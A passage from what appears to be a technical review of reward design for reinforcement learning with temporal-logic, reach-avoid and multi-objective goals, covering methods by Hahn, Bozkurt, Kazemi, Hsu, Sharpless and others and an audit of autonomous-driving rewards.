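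The sum also favours frequent visits. Hahn and colleagues compare a policy that is certain to produce an accepting transition every ten steps with one that, with probability 0.5, produces one at every step and otherwise produces none. The first policy always meets the goal, yet its return at γ = 0.99 is about 10.5, against 50 for the second. Raising γ doesn't help, because the ratio of the second return to the first approaches 5 to 1. Average reward also wrongly ranks the second policy higher, at 0.5 against 0.1.

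A correct reward must give the same value to every run with infinitely many accepting transitions, whether those transitions occur at every step or once every thousand steps.

### Ending the run at random

Hahn and colleagues achieve this by ending runs at random. At each accepting transition, the run ends with probability 1 − ζ, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if it ends. Otherwise, the run continues as before. The agent receives no other reward, and there is no discounting.

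A run with infinitely many accepting transitions wins the lottery with probability 1, however far apart those transitions are. The policy that is sure to make a visit every ten steps now has an expected return of 1, and the risky policy has 0.5, so each policy's expected return equals its probability of meeting the goal.

The method introduces error because runs with only finitely many accepting transitions can also win. After k accepting transitions, a run has won with probability 1 − ζᵏ. The trap that comes after 100 accepting transitions always fails the goal, yet it is worth 0.63 at ζ = 0.99 and only 0.01 at ζ = 0.9999.

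To bound the error, let f be the expected number of accepting transitions before a policy settles into its final set of states. The policy's return exceeds its probability of success by at most (1 − ζ)f. The best policy is therefore safe from being overtaken if

(1 − ζ) f_max < δ,

where f_max is the largest f for any policy that depends only on the current pair, and δ is the difference in success probability between the best such policy and the next best. If δ is 0.05 and f_max is 100, ζ must be above 0.9995. Both quantities depend on the transition probabilities, so a designer who doesn't know these can't calculate the threshold.

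The exception is when some policy meets the goal with certainty. Then any ζ between 0 and 1 works in theory, since only a policy that always succeeds can have a return of exactly 1. But the difference in return can be too small for a learner to detect. With ζ = 0.5, a policy that falls into a trap after 20 accepting transitions still gets the reward in all but about one run in a million.

Hahn and colleagues saw this in a test with two chains of states. One had accepting transitions along the way but ended in a loop without any, while the other had them only in its final loop. After 20,000 episodes of 80 steps, their learner rated the two chains equally when ζ was low, and its mixed policy succeeded half the time. At higher values of ζ, it picked the right chain every time. Its estimate for the wrong chain reached the true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

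The method found the best achievable probability of success in all 21 test problems, and a program that calculates the exact value confirmed this. But in 19 of these problems some policy succeeds with certainty, so the tests provide little evidence about the harder case, in which a badly chosen ζ can make the wrong policy optimal.

### Two discount factors

Bozkurt and colleagues use discounting instead of a lottery. Their method has two discount factors, γ_B for accepting states and a higher one, γ, for all others:

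- In an accepting state, the reward is 1 − γ_B, and everything afterwards is multiplied by γ_B.
- In any other state, the reward is 0, and everything afterwards is multiplied by γ.

Suppose for a moment that γ is 1. A run with k visits to accepting states then has a return of

(1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + … + γ_B^(k−1)) = 1 − γ_Bᵏ,

which is the chance of winning the lottery with ζ = γ_B. The two methods are then equivalent, because discounting by γ_B has the same effect on expected return as ending the run with probability 1 − γ_B.

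With γ = 1, the scheme is a form of eventual discounting, which RECREG uses for violations and *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (2023) uses for temporal logic goals. The only parameter left to choose is γ_B. The bound for ζ also applies to γ_B, so the error is at most (1 − γ_B)f, and a safe value depends on the same unknown quantities.

Bozkurt and colleagues keep γ below 1 because a learner without discounting can fail to correct estimates that are too high. Suppose every estimate starts at 1, the highest possible value. In a loop without rewards, the learner updates each state's estimate towards the best neighbouring estimate, which is also 1, so the estimates stay at 1 even though the loop is worthless. With γ below 1, every update lowers these estimates a little, and they converge to the correct values.

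The cost is that the time between visits matters again. If the robot visits an accepting state every n steps, its return is (1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_B γ^(n−1)). Bozkurt and colleagues used γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999 in their experiments, which gives these values:

| Steps from one visit to the next | Return (the correct value is 1) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.991 |
| 100 | 0.911 |
| 1,000 | 0.504 |

A robot that can reliably make a 1,000-step round trip would therefore give up that trip for a 0.9 probability of staying in the room forever.

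Bozkurt and colleagues prove that the returns approach the true probabilities if γ goes to 1 and (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) goes to 0, which means γ approaches 1 much faster than γ_B. For example, the designer could set 1 − γ_B to the square root of 1 − γ. They also prove that above some threshold for γ, the best policy for the reward is also the best policy for the goal. The threshold depends on the smallest difference between the success probabilities of any two policies, and they give no way to calculate it without the transition probabilities.

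Their two simulations show that the method can work with values chosen by hand. In the first, a robot had to reach one of several safe cells and stay there without entering an unsafe cell. Each move had a 20% chance of taking it sideways. The shortest route carried a 20% risk of entering an unsafe cell. After 100,000 episodes of 100 steps each, the robot had learned a longer route with no such risk. The grid was small, however, so the discount factors were never tested on long intervals between visits.

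According to Alur and colleagues, methods of this type are correct for some value of a parameter but don't specify how to compute it. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* likewise states that earlier approaches may miss the best policy unless the designer already knows a parameter that is usually unknown. The required value depends on the environment, so these methods are consistent with the theorem that no discounted reward is right in every environment.

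### One unbroken lifetime

The methods described so far also rely on episodes. Once the automaton for F G *charged* enters its "failed" state, the agent can earn no more reward until a new episode resets the automaton. A robot that learns continuously, without episodes, would earn no reward after entering that state.

Kazemi and colleagues solve this problem by letting the agent reset the automaton. From every automaton state, a reset leads back to the starting state and leaves the robot where it is. Their reward machine then gives:

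- 1 for an accepting transition;
- c, a negative number, for a reset;
- 0 for anything else.

The agent maximises the average reward. Resets also make the product communicating, as most average-reward algorithms require. Kazemi and colleagues assume that the environment is communicating, so the robot can always return to its starting position. Resetting the automaton there puts the whole product in its starting state, from which the robot can reach any other pair of environment and automaton states.

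A reset could make the agent forget a violation that still counts. To rule this out, Kazemi and colleagues allow only absolute liveness goals. If a trace satisfies such a goal, it still does after any finite sequence is added to its start. A satisfiable goal φ has this property exactly when φ is equivalent to F φ. If the agent resets only finitely often and the trace after the last reset satisfies the goal, the whole trace does too, because only a finite sequence comes before that reset.

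With an absolute liveness goal in a communicating environment, the best achievable probability of success is either 0 or 1. If the robot can reach a set of states in which it meets the goal forever, it can keep trying until it gets there, because nothing that happens on the way can make that set unreachable.

The preference for frequent visits is therefore harmless in a communicating environment. The reward failed in the earlier case because a policy that visited often could be less reliable than one that visited rarely. Here the only remaining danger is a policy that never stops resetting, which the penalty c is meant to exclude.

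### How large the reset penalty has to be

Suppose a policy goes on resetting forever, and resets make up a fraction p of its steps. Even if every other step were an accepting transition, its average reward would be at most

pc + (1 − p).

A policy that eventually stops resetting has an average of at least 0. Let p_min be a lower bound on p for all policies that reset forever and depend only on the current pair. Kazemi and colleagues set c* = −1/p_min and require c to be below c*. The average for a policy that keeps resetting is then at most

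−p/p_min + (1 − p) ≤ −1 + (1 − p) = −p,

which is negative, so no such policy can be the best.

If the penalty for resetting the automaton is too small, a policy that fails the goal can earn more than one that meets it. Suppose a robot must satisfy (F G *charged*) ∧ (G F *room*), which is also an absolute liveness goal. A careful robot visits the room for one step in every 100 and never lets its battery run low, so its average reward is 0.01. A reckless robot visits for eight steps in every 100, but it runs its battery down and resets the automaton each time, so its average reward is (8 + c)/100, where c is the negative reward for a reset. With c = −1, the reckless robot averages 0.07 and earns more than the careful one, even though it never meets the goal. The careful policy earns more only if c is below −7.

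In this example, the bound would require c to be below −100, because the reckless robot resets once in 100 steps. The bound is therefore sufficient but can be much stricter than necessary. It also depends on p_min, which a designer can't calculate without the transition probabilities. Average reward removes the need for a discount factor close to 1, but the designer still has to choose c.

The restriction to policies that depend only on the current pair is essential, as Kazemi and colleagues show with an environment of two states. One state is labelled *a*, the agent can move freely between the two, and the goal is F G *a*. An agent that goes to the labelled state and stays there has an average reward of 1. Suppose another agent stays there for one step, leaves and resets, then keeps returning, staying one step longer each time before it leaves and resets again. After 1,000 stays, it has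 about half a million rewarded steps and only 1,000 resets, so its average also approaches 1, whatever the penalty. But it leaves the labelled state infinitely often, so it never meets the goal. Following this policy requires an ever-growing count, so a learner that stores one choice for each pair can't adopt it.

To learn the policy, Kazemi and colleagues use Differential Q-learning, an existing algorithm that subtracts an estimate of the average reward, r̄, instead of discounting. After an action a in state s leads to a reward r and a state s′, it computes the error

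r − r̄ + max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

and adjusts both Q(s, a) and r̄ by a small multiple of it. The algorithm converges in a communicating product if the agent keeps trying every action and the step sizes shrink suitably. Kazemi and colleagues also speed up learning by resetting automatically, at the same penalty, when the automaton is in a state such as "failed" from which it can never accept.

### Results with and without episodes

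Kazemi and colleagues compared their method with those of Hahn and of Bozkurt on small environments with absolute liveness goals. In the first comparison, each agent had a single run of 10 million steps without episodes, and the researchers tried 200 random combinations of settings for each method in each environment. In many environments, neither of the earlier methods succeeded with any combination, while the new method succeeded with at least one in every environment. This supports the argument that the earlier methods need episodes, but it doesn't show that the new method is easy to tune, since many of its combinations could also have failed.

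In the second comparison, the earlier methods could use episodes, but the new method still could not. Kazemi and colleagues tuned all the settings by hand and used a model checker to confirm that each learned policy was optimal. The table shows five of the ten environments, with training times in seconds.

| Environment | States in the product | Penalty c | Kazemi and colleagues | Hahn and colleagues | Bozkurt and colleagues |
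|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| frozenSmall | 64 | −1 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 |
| grid5x5 | 100 | −1 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 1.02 |
| adverse | 507 | −150 | 8.51 | 7.09 | 12.56 |
| doublegrid | 5,183 | −2 | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 |
| busyRingMC4 | 15,426 | −1 | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 |

The new method was the fastest in three of the ten environments, tied in one, and slower than at least one other method in six. It was slowest in the two largest products. These results are respectable for an agent that has to recover from its own mistakes, but they give no reason to prefer the method when episodes are available.

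The penalties show that the theoretical bound is loose. The fraction of an agent's steps that are resets can't exceed 1, so −1/p_min is never above −1, and a penalty of −1 never satisfies the requirement. Yet a penalty of −1 was enough in eight of the ten environments. Kazemi and colleagues chose −150 in "adverse", however, so a designer can't assume that a small penalty will work. They could check their choices because the model checker had the transition probabilities, but the designer of a robot in an unfamiliar building couldn't run that check.

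### Which maintenance goals survive a lapse

Both weaker forms of maintenance, G F *charged* and F G *charged*, are absolute liveness goals, because adding a finite period with a low battery at the beginning doesn't affect whether they are met. Removing a finite beginning doesn't affect this either. For goals with both properties, Kazemi and colleagues prove that their construction also works if the robot starts in a part of the building that it eventually leaves for good, as long as it can move freely among the remaining states.

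For G F *charged*, the automaton has one state, and the machine gives a reward of 1 for every charged step. This is the same reward that failed to express strict maintenance. It is correct for recurrence under average reward in a communicating environment, although it encourages slightly more than the formula requires. A robot that charges its battery once a week satisfies G F *charged*, but one that keeps its battery charged most of the time earns a higher average reward.

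For F G *charged*, every successful policy has an average of 1, however long the robot takes to reach the point after which it stays charged. The construction is less useful if lapses are unavoidable. Suppose slipping wheels cause a lapse about once in 1,000 steps, whatever the robot does. No policy can then meet F G *charged*, so all policies are equally good by the theorem's standard. If the designer follows the bound and sets c below −1,000, a robot that guards its battery and resets after each lapse has a negative average. It does better by never leaving the "waiting" state, where it earns 0 and has no reason to recharge. With c = −10, guarding the battery has an average of about 0.99, so the robot keeps doing it. A designer who expects occasional lapses should therefore choose G F *charged* or a mild penalty.

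Strict maintenance, G *charged*, is not an absolute liveness goal, since adding one low-battery step to the start of a satisfying trace makes it false. In an unbroken lifetime, a single lapse violates the goal permanently. Every later policy then has probability 0 of meeting it, so the goal gives the robot no reason to recharge. A lapse is also likely, because the robot has to explore to learn, and its early mistakes are part of the same trace as its later behavior. G ¬*stairs* has the same problem, even if the robot survives a fall down the stairs.

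Adding resets to the automaton for G *charged* doesn't solve this, because it changes the goal. After each lapse, the robot could reset the automaton, take a penalty and start again, which amounts to pursuing F(G *charged*), or "reach, then hold". Kazemi and colleagues point out that resets can turn any goal φ into the absolute liveness goal F φ. That may be acceptable for a battery, but for a stairwell it would permit any finite number of falls, so a designer who wants the robot never to fall has to block the dangerous actions from its first step.

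## Scoring a path by its best or worst moment instead of a sum

All the rewards so far add up along a path, which caused many of the mismatches. Thousands of charged steps can outweigh one lapse, even though a single lapse violates G *charged*. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, instead scores a path by its best or worst moment, whichever decides the goal.

The designer supplies two functions of the state instead of a reward. The target margin l(s) is positive inside the target and negative outside it. The safety margin g(s) is positive outside the hazard and negative inside it. For the delivery robot, l could be the distance to the room's doorway, positive inside the room and negative outside. For the stairwell, g could be the distance to the top step, and for the battery it could be the charge minus 20.

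A path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on then has one of these scores:

- For an achievement goal, the score is the maximum of l(s_t) over all t.
- For an avoidance or strict maintenance goal, it is the minimum of g(s_t) over all t.
- For reach-avoid, it is the maximum over t of min(l(s_t), min over k ≤ t of g(s_k)).

Each step t is treated as a possible arrival, and its value is the smaller of the target margin at t and the lowest safety margin up to t. The reach-avoid score is the largest of these values, so it is positive exactly when the path enters the target without having entered the hazard. A battery that dips to 15% for one step gives a maintenance score of −5, however long it stays charged before and after.

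### The recursive equation

To learn these scores, an agent needs a rule that links each state's score to the next state's. Let V(s) be the best reach-avoid score available from state s, and suppose nothing is random.

1. If the robot counts the present step as its arrival, the score is min{l(s), g(s)}.
2. If it arrives later, the present safety margin still applies, and the rest of the score comes from the path that starts at the next state s′. The best such score is min{g(s), max_a V(s′)}.
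3. V(s) is the larger of these two numbers. Neither can exceed g(s), so they combine into

V(s) = min{g(s), max{l(s), max_a V(s′)}}.

Leaving out g gives the equation for reaching a target, and leaving out l gives the one for avoiding a hazard.

In this example, the robot is in a corridor of four cells and can move left, move right or stay put. The room is cell 4, and the stairwell opens beside cell 2. The last three rows of the table show a discounted version of V.

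| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target margin l | −3 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| Safety margin g | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| V | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| V at γ = 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.97 | 2 |
| V at γ = 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 1.70 | 2 |
| V at γ = 0.8 | −0.28 | 0.40 | 1.40 | 2 |

In cell 4, the robot has arrived, so V is min{3, 2} = 2. In cell 3, the robot can move to a cell worth 2, and the safety margin there is also 2, so V is 2. In cell 2, the next cell is worth 2, but the safety margin is only 1, so V is 1. Cell 1 has a wide safety margin, but the robot has to pass through cell 2, so V is also 1, the narrowest margin on the best route.

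### Discounting without false successes

The undiscounted equation has wrong solutions as well as the right one. If the learner starts with an estimate of 3 for every cell, the estimate for cell 1 never falls, because staying put leads back to cell 1, whose estimate is 3. The values 3, 1, 2 and 3 satisfy the equation in all four cells, even though no path from cell 1 scores more than 1.

Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, solved this problem with a discount factor. With the signs used here, which are the reverse of theirs, their equation is

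V(s) = (1 − γ) min{l(s), g(s)} + γ min{g(s), max{l(s), max_a V(s′)}}.

The discounted equation treats the run as ending at the present step with probability 1 − γ, in which case only the present margins count. Each update reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size, so the equation has only one solution, and standard Q-learning converges to it when the states and actions are finite.

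The discounted value never exceeds the undiscounted one, because the added term, min{l(s), g(s)}, is the score for arriving now, which is one of the robot's options and so can't exceed the best score. A positive value therefore means that a safe route to the target exists, but one may also exist where the value is negative, as in cell 1 at γ = 0.8. Hsu and colleagues proved that the set of states with a positive value grows as γ rises and, under mild conditions, approaches the full set of states with a safe route as γ approaches 1.

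A fixed γ still limits the method's horizon. If l is 1 in the room and −1 everywhere else, and the hazard is far away, a robot n steps from the room has a value of 2γⁿ − 1. At γ = 0.99, the value is positive only up to 68 steps away, and at γ = 0.9999, up to about 6,900.

In their first experiment, Hsu and colleagues simulated a particle that drifted upward at a constant speed, could be steered only sideways, and had to reach a box without hitting any of three obstacles. They compared their reach-avoid method with ordinary learning from a reward for arrival and a penalty for collision. With a well-chosen penalty, the ordinary learner did reasonably well, but it succeeded less often than the reach-avoid learner and often passed close to the obstacles. With a penalty one tenth as large, the ordinary learner learned much more slowly. The comparison isn't quite even, because the ordinary learner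 had a discount factor of 0.95 and the reach-avoid learner 0.9999. At 0.95, a reward 100 steps away counts for only about 0.006 of its full value.

The guarantee against false successes applies to the exact solution, not to a neural network's estimate of it. For a simulated car that had to reach an inner circle without leaving an outer one, the rate of false successes was 6.6% or 7.9%, depending on how sharply the car could turn. It was 20% for a lunar lander and 23.3% for a pursuit game between two cars.

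Hsu and colleagues therefore suggest simulating the learned policy from a given state and trusting only the simulated outcome. This eliminated false successes for the single car, as it must if the simulator is accurate. They also use the simulation as a shield that rejects any action after which the learned policy could no longer succeed. They say this shield preserves liveness, but like any shield for an achievement goal, it keeps success possible without ensuring that the agent reaches the goal.

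### Staying safe after arrival

The reach-avoid score doesn't depend on anything that happens after arrival, so it matches an until-formula rather than F *room* ∧ G ¬*stairs*. Suppose the floor of cell 4 slopes, so that a robot entering it slides into a second stairwell on the next step, where g is −1. The reach-avoid value of cell 4 is still 2.

Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, call the stricter task reach-always-avoid. They proved that an agent can solve it in two stages:

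1. It solves the avoidance problem alone. The result, V_A(s), is the best safety margin that the agent can maintain forever from s.
2. It solves the reach-avoid problem with min{l(s), V_A(s)} as the target margin.

A target state now counts only if the agent can stay safe after reaching it. On the sloping floor, V_A is −1 in cell 4, so the new target margin there is min{2, −1} = −1. The second stage then gives −1 in all four cells, which correctly shows that the task is impossible.

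Solving the two goals separately and taking the smaller value would not work. Sharpless and colleagues give the example of a person swinging a bat at a piñata that a friend is holding. The person may be able to hit the piñata, and may be able to avoid hitting the friend, but not both. The smaller of the two separate values is then positive, even though the combined task has a negative value.

Two achievement goals need a similar construction. In another of their examples, a boat upstream of two islands can reach either one, but the current is too strong for it to cross from one to the other. If V₁ and V₂ are the values for reaching each island alone, the combined target margin is

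max{min{l₁(s), V₂(s)}, min{l₂(s), V₁(s)}}.

This is positive only where the boat is at one island and can still reach the other.

Both tasks also require memory. A robot midway between two targets should go left or right depending on which target it has already visited. Sharpless and colleagues add two numbers to the state, the best or worst margins so far, and prove that no further memory can improve the result.

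### How well DO-HJ-PPO performs

The DO-HJ-PPO algorithm builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that improves a neural-network policy in small steps. It learns the component values, such as V_A, together with the combined value. Practice runs for the components start from states that the combined policy visits. Without this link, the algorithm did no better than a standard method for cost limits, because V_A could be accurate in states that don't matter for the task.

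Sharpless and colleagues tested DO-HJ-PPO on four simulated systems: a one-legged hopper, an F-16 fighter jet, a point robot among obstacles, and a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah. Each had a reach-always-avoid task and a two-target task. The jet, for instance, had to fly through a gate and then avoid the wall behind it. DO-HJ-PPO ranked first or second in success rate on every task against ten other methods, with 1,000 test runs per task. Most of the others usually met one of the two goals, but few met both in the harder environments.

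The comparison depends partly on how the researchers adapted the other methods, most of which maximise sums. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of posing the two-target task to the cost-limit method. Two never succeeded, and the third, which added the two targets' best scores, sometimes did.

### From two goals to temporal logic

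Sharpless, So and colleagues extend the approach to a large class of temporal logic formulas in *Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control* (2026). To score a formula, they replace "and" with a minimum, "or" with a maximum, F with a maximum over time and G with a minimum over time. They split the task into a graph of simpler values, each with its own recursive equation.

For example, to achieve the persistence goal F G *charged*, the agent first solves the avoidance problem for G *charged*, which gives V_A. It then solves an ordinary reaching problem with V_A as the target margin, so it heads for a state from which it can keep the battery charged forever.

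To reach N targets in any order, the agent has to reach one of them at a point from which it can still reach the rest. This requires a value for every set of remaining targets, 2ᴺ − 1 in all, or 1,023 for ten targets. Sharpless and colleagues point out that automata grow the same way. If the order is fixed, the number of values grows only in proportion to N.

Recurring goals are harder because they have no last visit to work back from. The solution in the paper is a loop. To keep visiting N targets, the agent must reach target i at a moment when it can still go on to target i + 1, and the last target leads back to the first. The reach-avoid-loop equation expresses this as

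Vᵢ(s) = (1 − γ) min{lᵢ(s), g(s)} + γ min{g(s), max{min{lᵢ(s), max_a Vᵢ₊₁(s′)}, max_a Vᵢ(s′)}}.

Sharpless and colleagues state that the equation's solution approaches the correct value as γ approaches 1, but the equation as printed doesn't have this property. With a single target, Vᵢ₊₁ is the same as Vᵢ, so the inner maximum is max_a V(s′). If the hazard is far away, the equation reduces to (1 − γ)l(s) + γ max_a V(s′), an ordinary discounted sum of margins that approaches the average margin as γ approaches 1. For a robot whose best route brings it into the room on one step in ten, with l equal to 1 there and −1 elsewhere, the value approaches −0.8, although the robot meets G F *room* and the correct value is 1.

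With two targets, the opposite error is possible. A robot stuck in the first target forever has V₁ = 1 if l₁ is 1 there, even though it never visits the second. The sign of the solution therefore doesn't show whether the agent can meet a recurring goal.

The equation can still produce useful behaviour. When the agent reaches one target, the policy for the next target takes over, so a robot that is free to leave doesn't stay at the first. Sharpless and colleagues also note that discounting favours shorter loops, which designers often want.

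### VDPPO in simulation and on hardware

The same paper's algorithm, VDPPO, trains one network for all the values in the graph and another for all the policies. Sharpless and colleagues compared it with four methods, including one that uses an automaton and one that gives PPO the formula's score as a reward. They trained each learned method with three random seeds and tested it from 256 starting states.

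In a simple world with buildings to avoid, every method could reach a single target, but all got worse as the number of targets grew. VDPPO performed best throughout, and it reliably visited up to 128 targets when their order was fixed. It also had the highest success rate in three more complex simulations: herding, package delivery, and a robot arm with a cube and a drawer. These tests measured success over finite runs, so they can't confirm that a recurring goal would be met indefinitely.

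The hardware tests used small Crazyflie drones and a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot. In the herding task, one drone and the Go2 had to drive three "sheep" drones through a narrow gap and then keep them at a target. The drone flew through the gap to gather the sheep, while the Go2 waited on the other side and blocked them from scattering. In the delivery task, two drones repeatedly visited changing targets and returned to the Go2 for supplies while avoiding collisions and a no-fly zone. The Go2 learned to move towards whichever drone needed it next. These demonstrations show that the policies can work on physical robots, but they don't measure how reliably.

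### What the margins add to the goal

A label such as *room* only distinguishes inside from outside, while a margin also needs a size. If the designer uses 1 for inside and −1 for outside, the score will still have the right sign, but the learner will see no progress until it reaches the room. Graded margins show progress, but they also introduce preferences that the goal doesn't contain.

Suppose the stairwell covers cell 2 of the corridor, so that g is −1 there and no safe route leads from cell 1 to the room. If the robot stays in cell 1, it scores −3, because it is 3 units from the room. If it drives through the stairwell to the room, it scores −1. The best policy by this measure is to drive through, because being one unit inside the hazard scores higher than being three units short of the room.

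Sharpless and colleagues acknowledge a related side effect in the VDPPO paper: an agent may reach a target and then move far away from it to increase its safety margin. They reply that the designer can rescale a margin without changing which states count as safe or as targets. Rescaling also works in the corridor, where setting g = −10 in cell 2 makes driving through score −10, so the robot stays where it is. However, the designer has to choose the scaling factor, much as they would have to choose the size of a penalty. The VDPPO experiments mostly use two-valued margins, which avoids part of the problem.

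### When outcomes are random

The derivation assumed that each action leads to one known next state. If the wheels can slip, the learner has to combine several possible margins, and their average is a poor guide to the chance of success. Suppose one route scores 10 half the time and −1 otherwise, while another always scores 1. The first has the higher average, 4.5, but fails half the time.

One alternative is to plan for the worst case. In the pursuit game, Hsu and colleagues assumed that the defending car always chooses the worst action for the attacker. For a robot with slipping wheels, this has the same drawback as a shield's worst-case model, because no action guarantees arrival. A learned defender may also be weaker than the true worst case. Hsu and colleagues searched for better defensive manoeuvres from starting states where the attacker beat the learned defender, and in 33% of these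 states they found one that beat the attacker.

DO-HJ-PPO instead averages inside the recursion. Sharpless and colleagues acknowledge that swapping the order of averages and maxima can change the result, so their proofs don't cover random dynamics. They tested the method with random dynamics by adding noise to HalfCheetah's velocities. In the reach-always-avoid task, DO-HJ-PPO's best success rate was 8% to 22% above that of the next method up to moderate noise, and at the highest level all methods did equally badly. In the two-target task, its lead was above 30% in all but one setting, where it was above 15%. These figures use the best of three training runs for each method, so a designer shouldn't expect a typical run to match them.

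Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, connect the value to a probability. They fix the target margin at M inside the target and the safety margin at M outside the hazard and −M inside it. With the signs used here, their equation is

V(s) = min{g(s), max{l(s), γE[V(s′)]}}.

Whenever V(s) is positive, the policy provably succeeds with probability at least V(s)/M. An agent can then minimise another quantity, such as battery use, while keeping this lower bound above a required level.

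The bound becomes loose on long tasks. A successful run that arrives at step T contributes only γ^T M, so a policy that always arrives safely at step 100 gets a guarantee of at most 37% at γ = 0.99. V(s)/M can never exceed the expected return from an ordinary reward of 1 on safe arrival, because failed runs can only lower the value. Using the value to bound a probability brings back the preference for speed over reliability.

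Pan and colleagues compensate by dividing the bound by the average of γ^T over successful runs, which gives an estimate of the probability rather than a guaranteed lower bound. They report lower costs than other methods and consistently high success rates in simulated control tasks.

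## When goals of different kinds conflict

The robot's full task combines an achievement goal, a maintenance goal and an avoidance goal, and sometimes the robot can't meet all three. An agent that maximises reward won't report the conflict. It looks for the policy with the highest return, however the designer adds up the rewards and penalties, and that policy may fail one goal to meet another. The designer therefore has to find the conflict and decide which goal takes priority.

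### Contradictions, obstacles and risks

Some goals contradict each other. Suppose one manager tells the robot to deliver a parcel to the server room, and another bans it from that room. The combined goal, F *server* ∧ G ¬*server*, is false on every trace. Software can detect this from the formula alone by checking whether the formula's automaton accepts any trace. The only remedy is to change one of the instructions.

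Other goals conflict only in a particular environment. Suppose the room is 90 moves from the dock, and each move uses 1% of the battery. After 80 moves the charge is down to 20%, so the robot can't satisfy both F *room* and G *charged*. Some traces satisfy both, but this robot can't produce them in this building. A second charger halfway would remove the conflict without changing either goal. To detect such a conflict, the designer needs to know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are.

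In the third case, pursuing one goal puts the other at risk. Suppose the only way to the room passes the stairwell, and the robot slips and falls down the stairs on 5% of trips. If the robot stays on its dock, it is certain to satisfy G ¬*stairs* but never reaches the room. If it sets off, it meets both goals with probability 0.95. Knowing the probabilities reveals this conflict, but someone still has to decide how much risk a delivery is worth.

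### What a fixed penalty trades

The usual way to make that decision is a weighted sum, with a reward of 1 for reaching the room and a penalty of C for a crash. Suppose that a short route takes 5 steps and reaches the room with probability 0.95, but otherwise ends in a crash at step 5. A safe route takes 50 steps and never fails. With γ = 0.99, the expected returns are

- short route: 0.99⁵ × (0.95 − 0.05C) ≈ 0.903 − 0.048C;
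- safe route: 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605.

The robot takes the safe route only if C is above about 6.3.

If the safe route is closed, the alternative to the short route is to stand still, which has a return of 0. The short route's return is 0.95 − 0.05C, so any penalty C above 19 makes standing still the best policy.

For a safe route of n steps, the threshold is 19 − 20γ^(n−5):

| Length of the safe route | Penalty above which the robot takes it |
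|---|---|
| 20 steps | 1.8 |
| 50 steps | 6.3 |
| 100 steps | 11.3 |
| 200 steps | 16.2 |

A crash penalty of 10 sets an exchange rate of one crash to ten deliveries. A robot with this penalty will accept a detour of 50 steps to avoid a 5% risk of crashing, but not one of 100 steps. The exchange rate is the same in every building, but the robot's behaviour depends on the routes available.

If the only alternative is standing still, a robot with penalty C accepts any risk below 1/(1 + C). This limit is 5% for a penalty of 19 and 0.1% for a penalty of 999, so the designer can check a penalty before training. Scores based on a path's best or worst moment need a similar check, because the scale of each margin determines which goal is sacrificed.

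### An audit of driving rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did such a check on published work in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and examined ten closely, often with help from the researchers who designed the rewards. Nine of the ten gave enough information to calculate the returns of specific trips.

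They first compared two trips. In one, the car drives successfully until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the trip that ended in a crash a higher return.

A reward function can easily rank crashing above staying parked. If a car earns 1 for every kilometre of a 10-kilometre trip and crashes halfway, it has already earned 5, so any crash penalty below 5 leaves it with a higher total than if it had stayed parked. Knox and colleagues left discounting out of their calculation, although nearly all the publications used it in training. Discounting can't reverse the result in this example, because it reduces the later penalty by a larger factor than the earlier rewards.

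The second test measured how much risk each reward function tolerates. It uses the probability of success p at which setting off is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash),

where G is the return of a trip. With returns of 0, 1 and −C, this gives p = C/(1 + C), which is 0.95 for C = 19, as in the robot example.

Knox and colleagues converted p into a distance per collision. At this probability, there are p/(1 − p) successful trips for each crash, plus the half trip that ends in the crash. The distance per collision is therefore (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) times the trip length. With the returns above, p/(1 − p) equals C, so a designer who wants at most one collision per million kilometres on 10-kilometre trips needs a penalty of about 100,000 times the reward for arriving.

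Under even the most cautious of the nine reward functions, it would be better to deploy a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 than not to deploy it. The drunk driver's crash rate is a rough estimate, made by multiplying the rate of police-reported collisions in that age group by an estimated 37 for alcohol, but a factor of 2,000 is too large to be explained by error in that estimate. One of the nine reward functions came from a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say it should not be held to real-world standards.

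One objection is that a realistic crash penalty would stop the car from learning to drive. Early in training the car crashes often, so it would correctly learn that standing still is better, and then never improve. Knox and colleagues answer that the designer can start from a reasonably good policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. This changes only the temporary training reward, not the reward that defines the task.

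The low penalties seem to have come from tuning by trial and error. All eight research teams in the audit that described their design process had adjusted the reward this way until the agent behaved satisfactorily. The resulting weights fit the training environment and the skill of that particular agent. As the two-route example shows, the same weights can lead to different behaviour when the options change. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still lists combining conflicting objectives among the main difficulties of designing rewards for driving.

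### Sorting outcomes into tiers

A designer can rank the goals instead of setting exchange rates between them. The strictest form of ranking is a lexicographic ordering, in which a lower-priority goal is used only to choose among policies that are equally good on every higher-priority goal. Several methods use rankings, but their guarantees differ.

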